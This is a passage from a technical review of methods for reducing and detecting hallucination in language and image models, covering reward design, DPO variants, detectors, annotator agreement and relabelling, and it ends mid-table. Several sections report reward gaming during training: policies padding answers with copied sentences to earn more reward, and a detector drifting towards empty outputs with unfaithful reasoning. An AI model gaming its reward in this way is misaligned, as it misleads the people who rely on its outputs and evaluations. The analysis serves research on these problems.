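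The factuality model flagged 25.1% of sentences from the starting policy, 21.9% from the preference-tuned policy and 18.4% from the policy with three rewards. These figures are only a rough measure of the gain, because they favour the last policy, which had trained against the same model, and because the model was only 77.8% accurate. It often erred on sentences that rephrased a passage instead of copying it. The model trained on overall preferences was weaker still, picking the answer that people preferred 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

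The comparison changed the labels, the number of reward models and the placement of rewards all at once, so it can't show how much the improved credit assignment contributed. In a cleaner test from the same paper, Wu and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to produce less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier. They rewarded one policy at the end for the whole text, and the other after each sentence for the change in toxicity that the sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to the reward for the whole text, apart from a constant, so both policies could earn essentially the same total. The average toxicity of the most toxic of four samples was 0.192 before tuning, 0.130 with a reward at the end and 0.081 with rewards after each sentence. The classifier used in training also scored these results, but this was true for both policies. The test is good evidence that the placement of rewards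 matters, though it did not measure hallucination.

The three rewards also conflict with each other. Every supported sentence adds 0.5 to the total, so the policy can increase its reward by writing more of them. Without the relevance model, average answer length grew from 102 to 179, mostly through copying from the passages. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and hallucinated a lot. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, average length rose from 75 to 110, and the share of sentences that passed the factuality model rose from 76% to 86%.

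### M-HalDetect and a loss for single segments

The next three experiments used models that describe images, where unsupported content means anything the image does not show. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) had the model InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs. Ten annotators divided the descriptions into segments labelled accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective remarks that a photograph can neither support nor refute, such as one about the vibrancy of urban life. The researchers released the 16,000 labelled descriptions as M-HalDetect.

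They used the labels in two ways. One was to tune InstructBLIP directly with a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, but these annotators had marked good and bad segments within single answers. The variant, fine-grained DPO, has this loss for each segment y, where x is everything that precedes it, including the image:

loss = −log σ( s · β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] )

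Here s is +1 for an accurate segment and −1 for an inaccurate one, so training raises the probability of accurate segments and lowers that of inaccurate ones, relative to the reference model. Because the loss contains only one segment, Z(x) no longer cancels as it does in ordinary DPO. The loss omits Z(x) anyway, and therefore no longer follows from the exact solution to the RLHF objective.

The other use was to train a reward model that classifies each sentence, then use it to pick the best of n descriptions. A version with only two classes, accurate and inaccurate, gave very high scores to sentences of analysis, so it would have favoured descriptions full of vague commentary. Gunjal and colleagues therefore used three classes.

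For the final test, people labelled descriptions of 50 new images using the same instructions. The score is the share of words that were accurate, excluding analysis. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its full probability distribution.

| InstructBLIP | Accurate share of words |
|---|---|
| Untuned, temperature 0 | 71% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis ignored, temperature 0 | 83% |
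| Fine-grained DPO, analysis ignored, temperature 1 | 75% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis treated as inaccurate, temperature 0 | 70% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis treated as inaccurate, temperature 1 | 58% |
| Best of 16 | 82% |
| Best of 64 | 87% |
| Worst of 64 | 53% |

Tuning cut the share of inaccurate words from 29% to 17%, the 41% reduction that Gunjal and colleagues report. Best-of-64 cut it to 13%, a 55% reduction. The tuned model's advantage was much smaller at temperature 1, where 25% of its words were inaccurate.

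Treating analysis as an error removed the benefit entirely. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely also makes the model less likely to stop, so it keeps describing the image after it has run out of accurate things to mention.

Gunjal and colleagues also used the same reward model to choose among descriptions from other models. Best-of-16 selection reduced the inaccurate share from 19.5% to 16.6% for LLaVA and from 52.4% to 29.3% for mPLUG-OWL. The paper's abstract gives the second reduction as 57%, but these figures give 44%. They noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic. The inaccurate share doesn't measure this, because a vague description can be entirely accurate.

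### RLHF-V and corrected segments

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct wrong segments, because marking them doesn't show what the model should have written. They collected about 1,400 answers from an image model called Muffin, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Each original answer and its corrected version formed a preference pair, like the pairs OpenAI made for GPT-4, except that people wrote the corrections.

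Yu and colleagues also changed how DPO scores an answer. Ordinary DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens. Their version, dense DPO, counts each token in a corrected segment five times and divides the total by the weighted number of tokens. If 8 tokens of a 64-token answer are in corrected segments, they carry 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%.

Human annotators then looked for hallucinations in answers to 146 test prompts. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

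| Model | Answers with any hallucination, out of 146 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 109 | 74.7% |
| Muffin tuned on VQAv2 only | 95 | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 84 | 57.5% |
| RLHF-V with dense DPO | 81 | 55.5% |

The abstract claims a 34.8% reduction in hallucination from 1,400 samples, but that figure covers only hallucinated objects. The share of answers containing them fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Across all types of hallucination, the reduction was 26%. Half of that came from supervised tuning on VQAv2, an existing set of short questions about images with human answers, before any corrections were used. Most of the rest came from the corrected pairs. The extra weight on corrected words made a difference of three answers, which could easily be chance.

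Yu and colleagues also tried replacing their corrections with 2,200 whole-answer rankings from another project. The rankings reduced hallucination about as much as 200 corrections did. This supports the case for precise labels, but the rankings compared answers from a different model, so they may have covered mistakes that Muffin seldom made.

### Fact-RLHF and a better-informed reward model

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected those rankings for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They kept one reward per answer and tried to make it more reliable. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers about images, at a cost of $3,000. The workers were instructed to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if neither answer had any.

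The reward model started from the same kind of image model as the policy, so it tended to misread images in the same ways and sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it either five human-written captions or three explanations of the correct answer along with the image. If the policy described a dog that none of the captions mentioned, the reward model could lower the score even if it had misread the image. The policy did not receive the captions or explanations. Their full method, Fact-RLHF, also penalised long answers, as well as wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

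To measure hallucination, Sun and colleagues wrote 96 questions that had caused the original LLaVA model to hallucinate. GPT-4 graded the answers without access to the images, using a list of the objects in each image and a reference answer written by a person. The supervised 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8. Ordinary RLHF left that score unchanged, although it raised the model's score on a general test of answer quality from 86.3 to 93.4. They attribute the difference to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher even though they were no more accurate. Fact-RLHF raised the hallucination score to 2.1, but it added the captions and the penalties together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

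GPT-4's grading is also open to doubt. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgments of two other models matched people's in 94% of cases. Yu and colleagues found it unreliable on the same questions because the text it received did not describe everything in the images, so they used human annotators. The annotators found hallucinations in 70.8% of the answers from LLaVA and 65.6% of those from the finished Fact-RLHF model. That difference also includes the effect of extra supervised training.

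### ANAH and its four classes

A text classifier can also benefit from extra facts. Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, built a set of about 12,000 labelled sentences from 4,300 answers in English and Chinese, each with an encyclopedia article as its reference. GPT-4 drafted the labels, and people checked and corrected them. Every sentence belongs to one of four classes. In an answer about the mathematician Omar Khayyam, for example:

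- *No hallucination*: he was known for his contributions to algebra and geometry, which the reference supports.
- *Contradictory*: he wrote "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The reference gives the title as "On the division of a quadrant of a circle".
- *Unverifiable*: he helped develop the decimal system, which the reference doesn't mention.
- *No fact*: "I hope my reply is helpful."

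The contradictory and unverifiable classes match the intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations described earlier. The "no fact" class is for text such as a polite closing line, which a classifier with only two classes would have to label true or false. Analysis in image descriptions poses a similar problem.

Ji and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on these labels. The first replaces the language model's output layer with one that outputs four scores, so it can serve as a fast reward model. The second writes out the relevant part of the reference, then the class, then a correction. With 20 billion parameters, the first detector was 72% accurate on new topics and the second was 80% accurate. Without the reference articles, their accuracy fell to 64% and 60%.

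Overall accuracy does not show how often a detector misses hallucinations, the error that matters most for a reward. The faster detector labelled 239 of 647 hallucinated sentences (37%) as free of hallucination, and the writing detector mislabelled 22%. Both wrongly flagged about one in ten clean sentences. If the faster detector supplied a sentence-level reward, more than a third of hallucinated sentences would receive the same reward as clean ones. Ji and colleagues proposed using it for fine-grained RLHF but did not test that use. A follow-up, *ANAH-v2* (2024), expanded the labels through repeated self-training. Its 7-billion-parameter detector outperformed GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations and reduced them when used to rank candidate answers, but this study did not tune the policy either.

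The labels are also evidence on whether errors in an answer are independent, as the five-sentence example assumed. In English answers, a sentence was hallucinated 58.5% of the time if an earlier sentence was, and 14.6% of the time otherwise. Ji and colleagues take this as confirmation that hallucinations accumulate, which would justify penalizing an early error partly for later ones. But their data mixed answers from two models. GPT-3.5, which was given the reference, hallucinated in 9% of its English sentences, while a weaker model that wrote without it did so in 57%. An early hallucination therefore suggests that the weaker model wrote the answer, which could explain most of the gap even if no error caused another.

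### A span detector trained by reinforcement learning

The writing detector was more accurate than the faster one, perhaps because it looked for evidence before deciding. By 2025, reinforcement learning had become a common way to train models to reason before answering. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a detector. Their model reads a source and a response, writes out its reasoning and lists the exact spans that the source does not support. They trained and tested it on RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people marked such spans in summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data.

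The reward was span-F1, an F1 score computed over characters. Precision is the share of characters flagged by the detector that annotators had also marked, and recall is the share of marked characters that the detector flagged. If annotators marked nothing in the response and the detector returns an empty list, the reward is 1.

Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, unlike PPO, doesn't use a value model. The detector generates several outputs for each input, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely.

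Span-F1 turned out to favour empty lists. On a clean response, the detector earns the full reward for an empty list, which is easy to produce. On a hallucinated response, it has to find the right words, and a small mistake in their location lowers the reward sharply. Suppose the detector produces eight outputs for each response. For a clean response, six are empty and earn 1, while two flag something and earn 0. The advantages of the six empty lists add up to +3.46. For a hallucinated response, four are empty and earn 0, while the other four flag spans and earn 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The advantages of these four empty lists add up to −2.44. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the two groups together push the detector towards empty lists. Su and colleagues observed the same pattern in real training, where precision stayed high and recall gradually fell.

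Reducing the reward for a correct empty list would not help. If the reward were 0.5 instead of 1, the group's average and standard deviation would both halve, so the advantages would stay the same. Su and colleagues therefore calculated the advantages first and then multiplied those for clean responses by 0.5. In the example, this reduces the clean response's push towards empty lists to +1.73, which no longer outweighs the −2.44.

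| Detector | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to reason | 16.2 | 26.2 | 12.3 |
| Same model, supervised training | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| Same model, GRPO | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| Same model, GRPO with the correction | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GRPO with the correction | 58.3 | 61.3 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted to reason | 42.2 | 30.0 | 71.2 |
| o3, prompted to reason | 51.2 | 43.2 | 63.0 |

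These scores are averages over the three tasks, measured against the human marks. The correction raised recall by 3.9 points but lowered precision by 2.0 points. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised F1 by 5.8 points over supervised training, and the 7-billion-parameter detector scored higher than OpenAI's much more general models. GPT-5 found more of the hallucinated text, but annotators had not marked 70% of what it flagged. Even the 14-billion-parameter detector missed 44% of the marked text.

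The reward depends only on the final list, and the reasoning before it can be poor. In one example, an article claimed that a restaurant offered catering, which the restaurant's data did not mention. Before training, the detector wrongly identified catering in the data and flagged nothing. After training, it flagged the right words, but its reasoning repeatedly raised the possibility of a typing error and never explained what was missing from the data. Su and colleagues nonetheless describe the learned reasoning as faithful.

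Several detectors from 2026 build on this approach. *SOPO* (2026) averages the same reward over several rounds of detection, so the detector earns more by correcting itself early. *HalluScope* (2026), which works on image models, adds a reward for naming the type of each error. Marked spans are expensive to collect, so *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses GRPO to train a generator of hallucinated examples alongside the detector.

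*HARPO* (2026) returns to using the reward model to tune a policy. It trained a reward model with and without span labels and tested both versions on RAGTruth. The span labels raised span-F1 from 44.4 to 50.4, but F1 for whole responses rose only from 77.4 to 78.1. Marking spans therefore makes the reward only slightly more accurate if the policy receives one reward per answer.

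## How well annotators agree on what is hallucinated

Span-F1 and ROC AUC both treat the annotators' labels as correct. When GPT-5 flagged text in RAGTruth that no annotator had marked, the flag counted as a false alarm, even if the annotators had overlooked an error. A reward model learns from the same kind of labels, so it matters how often annotators agree and which cases they disagree about.

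### Full and ambiguous errors

Chang and colleagues examined how well annotators agree on what is hallucinated in their task of rewriting listed arguments as prose. They took the arguments from ProCon, a Britannica website that covers 72 contested topics, and gave the model one to three arguments per side.

They labelled the responses themselves, separating full errors, which add or drop a whole argument, from ambiguous ones. Ambiguous errors include slightly changing the meaning ("consensus" becomes "unanimity"), losing part of an argument, and repeating an argument. Some ambiguous errors could still mislead a reader badly, such as attributing an argument to the wrong side.

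To test whether other people would assign the same labels, the researchers hired ten outside annotators. Five of the ten labelled each of 274 responses, without being told that a machine had written the text. Their majority vote matched the researchers' labels on 90% of the hallucination judgements and 94% of the judgements about dropped arguments. But Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well the annotators agreed with each other, was only 0.60 for hallucinations and 0.73 for dropped arguments.

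Alpha compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For yes/no labels, D_o is the probability that two annotators label the same response differently. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the labels differ, which is about 2q(1 − q) if annotators call a share q of the responses hallucinated. Alpha is 1 if annotators never disagree and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance.

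The majority vote can match the researchers on 90% of responses even when alpha is 0.60. Suppose that 75 of 100 responses are clearly clean, 5 are clearly hallucinated, and each annotator labels the other 20 at random with even odds. Two annotators then disagree on half of those 20, or 10% of all responses. Each flags 15% of responses on average, so by chance they would disagree on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 25.5%, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.255 = 0.61. The majority vote matches the researchers on the 80 clear cases and on half of the other 20, or 90% in total.

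Other mixtures would also fit the two figures, but random errors would not. If 30% of the responses were hallucinated and each annotator independently mislabeled one in ten, alpha would again be 0.60, but the majority of five would be right 99% of the time. A match of only 90% suggests that the disagreements cluster on certain responses, or that the annotators understood the definition differently from the researchers.

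Alpha also depends on how common hallucinations are. Two annotators who disagree on 10% of responses get an alpha of 0.80 if half of their labels are "hallucinated", and 0.44 if a tenth are. *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian benchmark, reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels. Its annotators checked 4,000 question-answering items that were meant to be hallucinated, and at least two of the three confirmed 3,829 of them. AC1 was 0.89. With labels this one-sided, alpha could have been low even though the annotators rarely disagreed.

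### What a classifier learns from deleted arguments

Full errors were too rare to supply many training examples, so Chang and colleagues made artificial ones. They created hallucinations by deleting an argument from the list, which meant nobody had to edit the response or label it again. They created dropped arguments by adding an argument to the list that the response didn't use. They also ran the listed arguments through a paraphrasing tool and checked the results by hand, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by matching words. They made 667 examples with artificial errors from 312 clean ones.

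They trained several versions of the hallucination classifier and tested each on errors that the generator had made by itself.

| Training data | Examples | ROC AUC, full errors | ROC AUC, ambiguous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers written by people, plus artificial errors | 181 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Clean answers from the model on 9 topics, plus artificial errors | 70 | 0.789 | 0.807 |
| The same, with paraphrased copies | 138 | 0.828 | 0.820 |
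| The same, with 28 more topics | 503 | 0.953 | 0.851 |
| The same, with organic full errors | 573 | 0.920 | 0.862 |

The classifier in the top row needed no new labels because it reused answers people had written to train the generator. It did worse than the second-row classifier despite having more than twice as many examples. Chang and colleagues conclude that a classifier may need training on responses from the model it will evaluate, even if the errors in them are artificial.

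The score on full errors fell from 0.953 to 0.920 in the last row, although the 70 organic errors were meant to improve it. Chang and colleagues suggest that 503 examples may already have been enough. They report no significance test for this comparison, so the drop could be due to chance.

The artificial examples were made by deleting whole arguments, which always produces a full error. Deletion can't produce an ambiguous error, such as changing "consensus" to "unanimity", so the classifier learned nothing about ambiguous errors from these examples. The test that gave the ROC AUC of 0.953 also left out ambiguous errors, which the researchers themselves found hardest to agree on. The high score may therefore reflect performance on only the easy cases.

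In use, a classifier has to detect both kinds of error. Because ROC AUC averages over the hallucinated responses, and both tests used the same clean ones, the score for a mixture is a weighted average of the two columns. If half of the hallucinated responses had ambiguous errors, the classifier trained on 503 examples would score 0.902 and the one also trained on organic errors would score 0.891. The latter would score higher only if that share were above three quarters. Chang and colleagues don't report the actual share.

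### Agreement on answers and on spans

Annotators agree more when the task leaves less to interpret. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers from 17 models against verified correct answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The study also defined hallucination narrowly, as a fabricated claim stated as fact, and counted a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty only as an error.

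Annotators who judged whether answers to factual questions were true reached a kappa of 0.81 in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026). Kappa averaged 0.83 in *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), where annotators compared an original output with a copy into which someone had edited an error. The comparison helped them see where to look, and people checking ordinary model output don't have that help. High agreement on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well people would agree on errors that models make on their own.

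Agreement is much lower when people have to find the wrong words themselves. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied one-line hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer descriptions. They recruited 124 crowdworkers to mark any words that contradicted the description, added something it didn't mention or took it out of context. Two workers marked each of the 496 advertisements.

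For the longer descriptions, the F1 score between the two sets was 0.199 when overlapping marks had to have the same error type, and 0.340 when any overlap counted. For the shorter ones, the scores were 0.106 and 0.284.

These low scores reflect carelessness as well as real ambiguity. Only 24% of the workers passed two attention checks, one of which was an obviously invented view of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The F1 scores seem to include everyone's marks, since 124 workers marking eight advertisements each would produce exactly two sets of marks for 496 advertisements. When experts at the travel company trivago reviewed 60 of the marked spans, they found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked facts as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find them in the description. This happened more with long descriptions. The two sets of marks nevertheless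 overlapped more on those descriptions, so agreement can rise without the labels getting better.

Span labels combine three judgements: whether there is an error, what type it is, and where it begins and ends. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a study of models that describe images, measures agreement on each separately. Annotators agreed more on one judgement when they agreed on the other two.

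### RAGTruth

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, used better-qualified annotators. They paid $25 an hour for people with degrees in English, communications or a related field. Six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, each responded to 2,965 prompts, which gave 17,790 responses. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data and reviews, or summarised news. Annotators marked the hallucinated spans and gave each one of four types:

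- *Evident conflict*: a source says that most of 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road, and the response says a team airlifted them.
- *Subtle conflict*: a law against "disparaging" trademarks becomes a law against "disqualified" ones.
- *Evident baseless information*: the data lists takeout, and the response adds delivery.
- *Subtle baseless information*: a recipe says to stir in onions, and the response says cooked onions.

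Two annotators labelled each response, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. In the final labels, 43.1% of responses contain a hallucination. If each annotator flagged about that share, they would disagree on 49% of responses by chance, and 91.8% agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.83.

Some decisions about how to define hallucination affected thousands of spans. Niu and colleagues counted details the source didn't mention as hallucinated, even if they were probably true. They tagged these spans, which make up 13.5% of the total, so that other researchers could leave them out.

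The annotators also had to decide how to treat empty fields in a restaurant's data. Some models took an empty parking field to mean that there was no parking, which the annotators counted as a hallucination and tagged separately. In the restaurant descriptions, 209 of GPT-4's 354 hallucinated spans came from empty fields, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. The two models look about equally unreliable until these spans are excluded, which leaves GPT-4 with fewer than half as many hallucinated spans as GPT-3.5.

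Niu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the labels. It detected hallucinated responses with an F1 of 78.7, compared with 63.4 for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo, but its span-level F1 was only 52.7. Like the classifier for lists of arguments, it found a larger share of the evident errors than of the subtle ones.

RAGTruth's flaws affect many detectors because researchers have few alternatives. According to *CORTEX* (2026), no other known public dataset has both retrieved sources and human-marked spans precise enough to test detection word by word. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that incidental features of the data may correlate with its labels. RAGTruth's annotators found hallucinations in 66% of responses from Mistral-7B and 14% of those from GPT-4, and in 69% of restaurant descriptions but only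 about 30% of responses on the other tasks. A detector could therefore score well above chance by recognising which model wrote a response or what kind of text it is, without checking the source.

### Relabelling RAGTruth

Later annotators found many errors that the original annotators had not marked. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAGTruth++ project, in which two people independently reviewed each of 408 RAGTruth responses. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

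Yu, Zhang and colleagues then relabelled all 2,675 responses in the test portion with help from a language model. The model checked every response, and two of the researchers reviewed those where its output differed from the original labels. The model flagged 1,546 responses, or 58%. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked nothing, but the new labels include at least one hallucination. The number of responses labelled as hallucinated grew by a factor of 1.68, which implies a rise from roughly 37% of responses to 62%.

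Some of the added spans are errors that the original annotators clearly missed. In one article, an illness had affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the response gave 100 passengers and 5 crew. Another response changed the name Joe Doe to John Doe. Other additions depend on how strictly one reads the source. The largest group, 39% of the 3,540 new spans, are "unsupported generalizations". In one of these, the source described a country as the easiest place from which to enter another, and the response called it a common route. The original annotators may have noticed this and let it pass, so oversights may not explain the whole increase.

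The review is also hard to assess. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 both as the number of responses the language model flagged and as the number whose labels changed. If both counts are right, the two reviewers changed the labels of every flagged response. Yu and colleagues then used the new labels to test their own detector, which also relies on a language model to check claims against the source. They inspected a random 70 of the responses where the language model agreed with the original labels, and found over 98% accurate.

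### When language models propose the labels

Reviewing only the disputed cases saves work, but it also gives the language model influence over the result. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, published enough detail to examine this. They used two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C with 235 and SummEval with 1,600, each with labels from three experts. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read every article and summary, then returned a reason and either a hallucinated span or "none". At least one model disagreed with the benchmark on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two people reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

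| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed labels reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Benchmark labels overturned | 22 | 78 |
| Switched from clean to hallucinated | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| Switched from hallucinated to clean | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |

The 22 overturned labels are 9% of the labels in QAGS-C. If the unreviewed disputed labels in SummEval were overturned at the same rate as the reviewed ones, about 12% of all its labels would change.

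The 56 SummEval summaries that switched from clean to hallucinated are surprising because this version of the dataset counts a summary as clean only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency. The models may have caught small errors that all three experts missed, or the models' output may have swayed the reviewers. The reviewers were the paper's first and last authors, who saw the models' reasons and spans before deciding and used their own definitions of hallucination.

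Across both datasets, the reviewers accepted 72 of the models' 78 proposals to label a summary hallucinated, but only 28 of 63 proposals to label one clean. Each proposed hallucination comes with a specific phrase and an argument against it, and someone who reads the article with that phrase in mind may judge the phrase more harshly than someone who reads it fresh. But real errors would also be easier to confirm after a model had pointed them out. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody reviewed the same summaries without the models' proposals.

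The voting rule also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided the label, with one vote each for the benchmark label, the two models and the two reviewers. When both models opposed the benchmark and the reviewers split, the models' label therefore prevailed three to two. But this can't explain most of the changes, because the reviewers had independently agreed on 36 of the 41 disputes in QAGS-C and 83 of the 100 in SummEval.

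Atasoy and colleagues report that both models became more accurate under the new labels, with Gemini rising from 87.7% to 96.2% on QAGS-C. But their procedure could not have lowered the two models' average accuracy. Overturning a label that both models disputed raises both scores, and overturning a label that only one disputed raises that model's score by as much as it lowers the other's. Nobody reviewed the summaries on which the models and the benchmark agreed, so any errors they shared remain in the data. Relabeling can also change how large an improvement from tuning appears.

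To avoid steering its annotator, *CrossHallu* (2026) had someone fluent in Arabic and English judge a sample of answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The annotator and GPT-4o agreed on 91.1% of the answers. Kappa and AC1 were both 0.82, so the imbalance between hallucinated and clean answers had not distorted the result. A relabelling project could have some of its disputed cases judged blind in the same way and compare the decisions with those of reviewers who saw the model's reasons.

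### Choices before labelling begins

The definition has to specify how annotators should label cases they tend to disagree on, such as true details that the source doesn't mention, empty fields and hedged guesses. The safest approach is to give such cases their own tag, as RAGTruth does, because developers can then change what they penalise without paying for new labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) similarly uses four sentence-level labels, treating "contradicted" and "not mentioned" as unfaithful, and "supported" and "supplementary" as faithful.

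A project can turn span labels into sentence labels, or sentence labels into a label for the whole answer, but the reverse requires guesswork. For one dataset with only sentence labels, *CORTEX* had to treat every word of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. People, including the workers for Fine-Grained RLHF, agree better on sentences than on exact words, so sentence labels are a reasonable default for a reward that applies to each sentence.

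Adding annotators reduces errors from carelessness but does little to resolve real ambiguity. If each annotator independently gets 10% of labels wrong, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. But if each annotator is equally likely to choose either label for a response, so is a majority of five. It therefore makes sense to start with two annotators and add a third when they disagree, as RAGTruth did.

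A project with less money can have one person label everything and a second label a sample. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, one annotator labelled 900 answers and a second labelled a third of them. Even five labels per response can be affordable when the task is short. Chang and colleagues paid for 25 hours at $49 an hour, or about 90 cents for each of 1,370 judgements.

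The last decision is how to handle the disagreements that remain. Annotators can discuss them until they agree, as in *Halluverse-M^3*, or a project can drop the items that fail a vote, as *PerHalluEval* did. Dropping items raises agreement and detector scores because it removes hard cases, but a policy will still produce such cases during training. A project can also keep the share of annotators who saw an error. Schmidtová and colleagues did this for a separate set of 120 advertisements, each judged by about 20 people, and *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* stores a share with every marked span.

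How annotators' votes are combined into a label can matter a lot when the classifier is used as a reward model. Suppose the classifier reproduces its training labels perfectly and β is 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues later used to tune a model on a similar task. With majority labels, an answer that three of five annotators call hallucinated gets a reward of 0, and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an undisputed clean answer over this one by exp(10), or 22,026. If one of the three changes their mind, the disputed answer gets a reward of 1, the same as the clean answer. If the label is the share of annotators who found no error, that change raises the reward only from 0.4 to 0.6, and the factor falls from 403 to 55.

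## Tuning on a few hundred labels with LoRA, 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tuned a model to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding new ones, a task Chang and colleagues had used to study annotators. They had labels for roughly a thousand responses, but only 91 prompts for tuning and testing the policy. Most of their paper is about a way to change β after training, and the hallucination experiment is one demonstration of it.

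### The reward model

The reward model was Google's language model PaLM 2, tuned with LoRA. Each example contained the prompt with its list of arguments, a model's response, and a yes/no label from a person. Paid outside raters checked the quality of the labels. Liu and colleagues report a total of 1,888 examples, but their splits of 723 for training, 242 for validation and 223 for evaluation add up to 1,188. The two totals differ in only one digit, so one of the numbers may be a typing error.

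Of the 723 training examples, 388 (54%) contained hallucinations. Chang and colleagues found errors in only about a fifth of responses on this task, so the researchers who built this training set probably selected or created hallucinated examples to balance it. If they created them, the reward model's ROC AUC of 0.986 may overstate how well it detects errors a model makes by itself, because artificial errors can be easier to detect, as Chang and colleagues found with their classifier.

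A classifier could also score 0.986 by separating 97.2% of hallucinated responses perfectly from clean ones and scoring the other 2.8% just like clean responses. Tuning can't suppress the hallucinations this classifier misses, because the optimal policy raises their probability by the same factor as that of clean answers. If the reference model hallucinates in 20% of its answers, the undetected hallucinations make up 0.56% of all answers. At β = 0.1, about one answer in 144 would still contain a hallucination after tuning, compared with one in 88,000 with a perfect classifier.

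### The 91 prompts

The policy was a second PaLM 2 model, also tuned with LoRA, with β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues split the prompts into 60 for training, 20 for validation and 11 for evaluation. Each prompt came with a user's question on a sensitive topic, arguments on both sides and an example of a good answer.

Reinforcement learning can work with few prompts because it can use each one many times. The policy sampled at temperature 1, so the same prompt usually produced a different answer each time, and the reward model could score every new answer without another human label. Training ran for 1,000 steps, so even with one prompt per step, each of the 60 prompts would have come up about 17 times.

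The paper describes a set this small as compatible with LoRA, but it doesn't compare LoRA with full tuning on this task, or 60 prompts with a larger number. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether LoRA is the reason 60 prompts were workable.

### Changing β without retraining

Developers rarely know in advance which β will work, and they usually train several policies with different values. Liu and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, decoding-time realignment, which needs only one tuned policy and the reference model. It follows from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. Write q for the optimal policy at the β used in training. Rearranging the solution gives

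exp( r(x, y) / β ) = Z(x) · q(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

Dividing β by a number λ raises the left side to the power λ. The optimal policy at the new strength, β/λ, is therefore

q_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · [ q(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]^λ / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The old Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. The reward has dropped out too, which means that nobody has to run the reward model again.

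Z_λ(x) is still a sum over every possible answer, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to produce probabilities. Logits are log probabilities plus a constant, so multiplying powers of probabilities amounts to adding weighted logits:

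next-token probabilities = softmax( λ · h + (1 − λ) · h₀ )

Here h stands for the logits of the tuned model and h₀ for those of the reference model. The rule gives the reference model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. Values above 1 amplify the change that tuning made to the logits. At λ = 5, for example, the rule takes five times the tuned logits and subtracts four times the reference logits.

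Suppose the model has just restated the last argument on the list, and the next token either ends the answer or begins an extra claim. The reference model begins the extra claim 30% of the time and the tuned model 5% of the time. Each increase of 1 in λ then multiplies the odds of the extra claim by 0.12:

| λ | Equivalent β | Chance of beginning the extra claim |
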